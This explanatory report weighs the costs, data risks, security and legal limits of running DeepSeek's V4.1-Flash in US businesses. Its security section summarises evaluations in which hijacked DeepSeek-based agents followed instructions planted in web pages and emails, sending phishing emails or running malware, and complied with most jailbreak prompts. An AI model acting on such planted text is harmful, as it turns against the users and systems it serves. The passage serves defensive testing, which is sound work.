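Self-hosting on the eight-GPU machine costs ten times as much as the API. The machine is fast enough to break even, but the company doesn't have enough work for it. At DeepSeek's speeds, even 5,100 calls per programmer would use less than half its capacity during an eight-hour day, and it would sit almost idle for the other 16 hours of each weekday and all weekend. Renting the machine only during office hours would lower the cost, but the company would have to save its caches elsewhere or prefill everything again each morning. Two B200s can hold the model, though they leave less room for caches and may be too slow at busy times. None of these costs includes an engineer to keep the service running.

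A host that sells tokens to others can fill its chips more easily, but it has a lot of competition. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers of the model on 8 October. Morph charged $0.023 per million input tokens, less than a sixth of DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input, but its price of $0.01 for cached input was over three times DeepSeek's. With Zephyr's mix, the average price per million tokens is $0.014 at Morph and $0.012 at DeepSeek. Competitors can more easily undercut DeepSeek's peak average of $0.024, but this mainly helps them win customers who need the model during Chinese office hours.

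Zephyr also claimed that any second-tier host could now make margins above 90%, according to APPSO. At a rent of $4 per GPU-hour, that would require revenue of more than $40 per GPU-hour, which is more than DeepSeek says it earns. APPSO adds that small hosts often use so little of their capacity that their token sales don't cover the data centre's electricity bill.

Offline work changes the calculation because the operator can rent the chips for only as long as the job lasts. The insurer's 200,000 contracts contain 819 million new input tokens, and summaries of 300 tokens each add 60 million output tokens. DeepSeek's API would charge $159 for this off-peak. Eight rented B200s cost $32 an hour, so self-hosting is cheaper if the job takes less than five hours. At DeepSeek's speeds, the computation would take about half an hour, leaving plenty of time to download the model and start the engine.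 If the whole job took three hours, the insurer would save $63. That wouldn't cover an engineer's pay for the morning, but with 20 million contracts the API would cost $15,900, while the chips would cost about $1,600 at DeepSeek's speeds or $3,200 at half those speeds.

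## Deciding whether to use Chinese open models in a US business

Most US companies that use AI already pay for an American model, so they first have to decide whether to replace it, and then compare ways of running DeepSeek's. On 20 October, the day DeepSeek released DeepInfer, Wright argued on the technology site Gizmodo that the release would give more of them a reason to switch. Wright reasoned that companies are cutting their AI budgets and DeepInfer makes a cheap model even cheaper to run, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to lower their costs or lose customers.

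Wright's example of the cuts is the consulting company Accenture. Earlier in 2026, Accenture reportedly told senior staff that they had to use AI to be promoted to leadership. It has since told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Anthropic's Claude, according to the news site 404 Media. That is very little for a programmer. At the Claude Opus prices in the TraceLab study, the median coding-agent step cost about 7 cents, so $29 pays for about 400 steps a month, or 20 per working day. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, $29 would pay for about 47,000 steps a month.

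Accenture, a large customer, evidently wants to spend less on Claude. But we can't infer DeepSeek's share of the work from the cap, because Accenture's staff may have moved to a cheaper American model or may be using AI less.

### Comparing the prices

Wright compares V4.1-Flash with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The DeepSeek prices come from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies, and are less than a quarter of what DeepSeek itself charges.

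| Price per million tokens | Input | Output | How many times as much Astra costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter | $0.035 | $0.12 | 286 (input), 417 (output) |
| V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | 67 (input), 83 (output) |
| V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | 33 (input), 42 (output) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | – |

A very low price is also a reason to check what the host is selling. APPSO claims that some small hosts with mostly idle chips secretly substitute a cheaper model or tighten the model's limits. It doesn't name any of them, but an operator can look for this with the same tests used on a new deployment.

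Even at DeepSeek's own prices, comparing V4.1-Flash with Astra overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because V4.1-Flash is a small, fast model and Astra is one of OpenAI's most capable. A company satisfied with V4.1-Flash might be equally satisfied with a small American model, and OpenAI has sold such models at similar prices for some time. In August 2025, it launched GPT-5 nano at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. That is less than DeepSeek now charges for V4.1-Flash, though GPT-5 nano is a much weaker model.

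On 23 September 2026, four weeks before DeepInfer came out, Wallstreetcn asked in a headline about a price war whether GPT had become cheaper than DeepSeek. If OpenAI was already cutting prices then, it may have been responding to competition from DeepSeek's models, but it can't have been responding to DeepInfer's release.

### Cost per finished task

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs more of them or fails more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found an example in September 2025 when it compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The models and prices have changed since, so the result is weak evidence about V4.1-Flash, but companies should measure what each model costs for similar performance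 on their own work.

If $m$ is the cost of the model per attempt, $r$ the cost of checking the attempt and $s$ the share of attempts that succeed, each finished task costs on average

$$\frac{m + r}{s}$$

Suppose a programming task takes 50 model calls, each the size of the median GitHub Copilot call. The task costs about 5 cents with V4.1-Flash at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, and $6.27 with Astra if OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. Suppose also that V4.1-Flash succeeds 60% of the time and Astra 90% (both rates are invented), and that an engineer's time costs $100 an hour.

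| Who checks each attempt | V4.1-Flash, per finished task | Astra, per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | $0.09 | $6.96 |
| An engineer, for 6 minutes | $16.76 | $18.08 |
| An engineer, for 15 minutes | $41.76 | $34.74 |

V4.1-Flash is 77 times cheaper than Astra when automatic tests check the work. If an engineer has to check it instead, Astra becomes cheaper once each check takes more than about seven and a half minutes, because the company pays for the engineer's time on every failed attempt. V4.1-Flash therefore has its biggest cost advantage on work that a program can check, such as code with good tests, and on work so easy that the model almost never fails.

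A company can also use both models, sending every task to V4.1-Flash first and then sending Astra only the 40% that fail the automatic tests. This costs about $2.56 per task in model fees before any repeat attempts, compared with $6.27 for sending everything to Astra. It requires tests that reliably catch failures.

### How much DeepInfer changes for a customer

Customers of DeepSeek's API gained nothing directly from the release, because DeepSeek was already running its service on DeepInfer and did not change its prices. Other hosts can lower their prices if DeepInfer is faster than the software they use now. If a host that charges $0.15 for new input saves 5% and passes it all on, its price falls to about $0.143, and Astra costs 70 times as much instead of 67. A company that turned down DeepSeek's model at the old price is unlikely to change its mind over such a small difference.

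Wright also cites a McKinsey forecast that inference will use most of the computing power in data centres by the end of the decade. The forecast supports the point that running costs matter more and more, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Anthropic, which can also improve their own inference software.

Requesty's chief executive, Thibault Jaigu, thinks deployment is getting easier but still takes chips and skill, and his view fits the evidence better. In a fuller quotation on Wallstreetcn, he says DeepSeek's message is that anyone can host its models, though there are some tricks to doing it efficiently. A company with 200 programmers would pay ten times as much for its own eight-GPU machine as for the API, and free software would barely narrow that gap because most of the cost is the machine.

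Trying the model out has become cheap, though. Unsloth AI, a California company that compresses models for small machines, has made a version of the October update that runs on a device with 128 GB of memory. Unless part of the model stays on disk, Unsloth would have to store each of the backbone's 552 billion parameters in less than two bits, under half of what DeepSeek uses for the experts. Compression that strong can make the answers worse, so a developer can use this version to learn how the model behaves but should run quality tests on the original. Unsloth's files are made for llama.cpp and similar programs, so this option doesn't depend on DeepInfer.

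Cui Tianyi, who leads DeepSeek's Harness team, wrote on X that DeepSeek wanted companies everywhere to deploy its models and make money from them, APPSO reports. Gao Xi, a research engineer at the company, said the opponent in AI is time rather than other developers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. Neither describes the release as an attack on American companies.

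OpenAI and Anthropic could still lose business if Cui's hope comes true. Many US companies would never send their data to DeepSeek's servers in China but might buy access to the same model from an American host. If DeepInfer helps such hosts offer it reliably and at a profit, they can compete for customers DeepSeek can't reach. That competition seems more likely to put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic than a price cut of a few per cent.

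### Evidence that US companies are switching

In June, months before DeepInfer came out, TechRadar reported that US tech firms were shifting to DeepSeek and linked this to the rising cost of American AI (Hale, 2026, *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*). "Many" could mean dozens of companies or thousands, but the report's date shows that firms had reasons to try DeepSeek before they could download DeepInfer.

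In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13% over the year. But OpenRouter's customers come from all over the world and are mostly developers who like to switch between models. The data doesn't include large US companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through their cloud provider.

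A model's share of tokens is also a poor guide to its share of revenue. If 30% of input tokens went to a model priced at $0.15 per million and the rest to one priced at $10, the cheaper model would account for less than 1% of the revenue from those tokens. A Chinese model could therefore gain a large share of tokens while American companies lost little revenue.

Named companies are better evidence of serious use, but there are fewer of them. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. This shows that a large American business was willing to use a Chinese model to serve its customers, though the model came from Alibaba rather than DeepSeek. ModelIndex.ai listed 31 providers for V4.1-Flash in October, which shows that hosts expect demand, but not how much they found or how much of it came from the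 US.

Even with good data, it would be hard to separate DeepInfer's effect from everything else that happened that week. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on about 17 October, the US government announced its ban on 19 October, and DeepInfer came out on 20 October. Use could rise because the model improved or fall because of the ban. It would be much clearer evidence if an American host said it had cut its prices because it moved to DeepInfer.

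### Where the prompts go

Companies sometimes treat "using DeepSeek" as a single decision, but the risk to their data depends on who runs the model.

| How the company uses V4.1-Flash | Who receives the prompts | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or API | DeepSeek, on servers in China | Whether any of the data is confidential, personal or under export control |
| A router such as OpenRouter | The router and whichever host it picks | Whether the settings exclude DeepSeek's own servers |
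| An American host | That host | How long it keeps prompts and who can read them |
| Its own or rented chips | The company, and possibly its cloud provider | Whether its own servers and logs are secure |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ordered the federal ban, is mainly concerned with the first row. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out the department's reasons, including the wide powers that China's legal system gives its security services to enter private companies' systems. DHS also warns that DeepSeek collects personal information when someone creates an account and may track users' devices, and that prompts could give China useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes.

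A private company faces a similar risk with its trade secrets. It could also break the law by including controlled technical data, such as certain aircraft designs, in prompts sent to a server in China, because US export rules can treat this as an export that needs a licence.

These problems don't arise in the same way if the company runs the downloaded model itself, because the prompts and answers never reach DeepSeek. Using an American host also avoids sending data directly to DeepSeek, but the company then depends on the host's promises. Reading the contract is especially important with the cheapest hosts, because some may keep prompts or pass requests to another provider.

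### Testing the model and the server

Self-hosting doesn't make the model itself safe. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that DHS cited the risk of malware as well as data protection. According to the order, the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". An operator can reduce the simplest version of that risk. A parameter file in the common safetensors format contains only numbers and a description of them, so loading it doesn't run any code. Programs that come with a model can contain malware, as can files in some older formats. The company should therefore download the files from DeepSeek's official account, check their fingerprints and review any code before running it.

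The model's behaviour is a more difficult problem. An agent that reads web pages or emails may find text that an attacker wrote to take control of it, such as an instruction to forward the user's passwords. CAISI simulated such attacks in its 2025 evaluation. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents using leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

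CAISI also made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get around a model's safety training. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. V4.1-Flash is several releases newer and may do better or worse. But any weakness of this kind is in the model's parameters, so a downloaded copy would have it too.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The share of programs with serious security flaws rose from about 19% under ordinary conditions to about 27%. Few US companies will mention Tibet in their prompts, but the result shows that an irrelevant detail can lower the quality of the code without visible warning, and tests with neutral prompts would miss this.

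Before adopting V4.1-Flash for agents, a company should run its own version of CAISI's test. It could put a few hundred fake instructions in the documents and web pages its agent reads, then compare how often V4.1-Flash and its current model follow them. Whatever the result, the agent should have access only to the files and tools it needs, and a person should approve actions such as payments. American models need the same limits because attackers can sometimes hijack them too.

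Attackers can also get in through the serving software. In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a flaw that had spread between AI frameworks because developers copied code from one another. The affected frameworks accepted messages over the network and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. An attacker who could reach the right network port could take over the server. Oligo found versions of the flaw in vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, among others.

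DeepInfer is descended from vLLM but may not contain the flaw. Operators should still check how its processes exchange messages and block outside access to the ports they use. DeepInfer has no API server, which gives attackers one less target, but an operator who adds one also has to add logins, encryption and limits on how much each user can request. The older frameworks have an advantage here because many more people look for and report their flaws.

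### Whom the federal ban binds

The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove those they already had. The order dates from 24 July 2026, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The official notice appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October, the day DeepInfer came out.

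The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek. A US retailer with no government customers can therefore keep using V4.1-Flash. Companies that sell to the government need to check whether the ban affects them, because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

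A civilian agency would probably have to stop using a document-search service built on V4.1-Flash, even if the company selling it ran the model on its own chips in Ohio and sent no data to China. The ban therefore doesn't distinguish between using DeepSeek's API and self-hosting the model, although most of the risks DHS lists come from the API and the app.

"DeepSeek implementations" could mean only DeepSeek's models, or it could also include kernels that DeepSeek wrote. vLLM and SGLang can use these kernels when they run other companies' models, so a supplier that serves an American model through either framework may be running DeepSeek's code. Such a supplier should ask the agency's contracting officer to say in writing whether the term covers the kernels.

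Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. According to Bot Mutiny, the notice leaves unclear when that period began. If it began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, before the order was public. If it began when the order was published on 20 October, it runs until 19 December. The agency must give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential part of its work, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides. Only agencies can apply, so a supplier that wants an exception has to persuade its customer to request one.

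### What contractors have to check

The ban is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act set up a council that investigates suppliers and recommends action, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The DeepSeek order doesn't cover national security systems, but contractors can't assume they may use DeepSeek there. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that a law passed in December 2025 already restricted its use in such systems for intelligence work.

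Under a clause called FAR 52.204-30, contractors may not supply a banned product or use one in carrying out the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. They must also check SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, for new orders banning products during the contract.

It is unclear exactly what counts as using a product. The question came up in 2025 with the first order under the act, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis. The National Law Review warned that contractors could only guess what the clause prohibited. For example, a software company's programmers might use a coding agent based on V4.1-Flash. If the agent writes part of a program for a civilian agency, the company has probably used DeepSeek in carrying out the contract. The company has a good argument that it has not if the agent only helps with the company's own website. But the same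 programmers often work on both, and they may copy code between projects.

The safest arrangement is to keep V4.1-Flash away from all government work, with separate accounts and logs to prove it. Under the National Law Review's advice on Acronis, which also applies here, a contractor should first find out which of its contracts the order covers, then make reasonable enquiries about whether it sells or uses the banned products. For DeepSeek, that means asking software suppliers which models their AI features run on, since the model behind a customer-service tool may not be named.

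New contracts may bring further conditions. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued an AI purchasing policy that it can apply before finishing formal rule-making (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors should read the AI terms in each contract rather than assume they match the last one.

The restrictions could also spread to other Chinese developers, so a contractor that replaces DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi may have to change models again. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. The accusation doesn't ban private use, and the DHS order doesn't rely on it. But the title of a Congressional Research Service briefing on the order, as listed by Targeted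 News Service, refers to removing Chinese AI models in general.

American models also carry political risk. A federal appeals court backed the Defense Department's decision to remove Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Contractors have good reason to keep a second approved model ready, whichever country their first one comes from.

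### State rules

Several states restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, long before the federal order. On 11 February, Virginia's governor banned it from state government devices and networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists reasons including Chinese access to users' data, unencrypted transmission and weak resistance to jailbreaks. The first two concern DeepSeek's app and service, but a self-hosted model may also be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

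Virginia's order also binds companies that work for the state. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), contractors may not download or use DeepSeek's AI on equipment that the state owns or leases, and nobody may do so over the state's wireless networks. A consultant who opens a DeepSeek-based coding agent on a personal laptop in a state office could break the order by using the office Wi-Fi. Using the agent on that laptop at home would not break either rule, though the consultant's contract may contain others.

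The governments of Texas and New York also acted without waiting for new laws, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills. Those bills covered other Chinese AI models as well as DeepSeek's, but only on state-issued devices. A company with public-sector customers in several states should check each state's current rules, because much may have changed since 2025.

### Export rules and the next model

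The US could also put DeepSeek on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods, software and technology without a licence. A government committee has approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the department had not added them by mid-June, according to MEXC's *Trump Administration Delays Blacklisting DeepSeek and 100+ Chinese Tech Companies* (2026). The department had added nobody to the list since the previous October, the longest pause in more than ten years. Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the government wanted to avoid raising tensions with China.

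A listing would mainly limit what American companies can send to DeepSeek. A US business that had already downloaded V4.1-Flash could probably keep using it, because the business would be receiving technology rather than exporting it. It would need legal advice before giving DeepSeek private technical help, such as a detailed report on a fault in DeepInfer. The rules usually don't cover improvements that it publishes openly. Banks and cloud providers might also become more cautious, which could make it harder to pay for DeepSeek's API.

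The larger effect would be on future models. US rules already limit DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and a listing could make American hardware and software even harder to buy. Huawei's Ascend chips can do some of the work, but each produces far fewer tokens than a B200. With fewer or slower chips, DeepSeek would have less computing power for training, so a successor to V4.1-Flash could arrive late.

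A delay wouldn't affect a model that a company has already downloaded, but that model would gradually fall behind its competitors. DeepInfer currently runs no other model, so its users would also have to change frameworks to switch to a different developer's model. Companies that use vLLM or SGLang could keep their servers and most of their settings. It also helps if their applications use a common API format and they keep a set of test tasks, because they can run the same tasks on a replacement and compare the cost per finished task before they switch.
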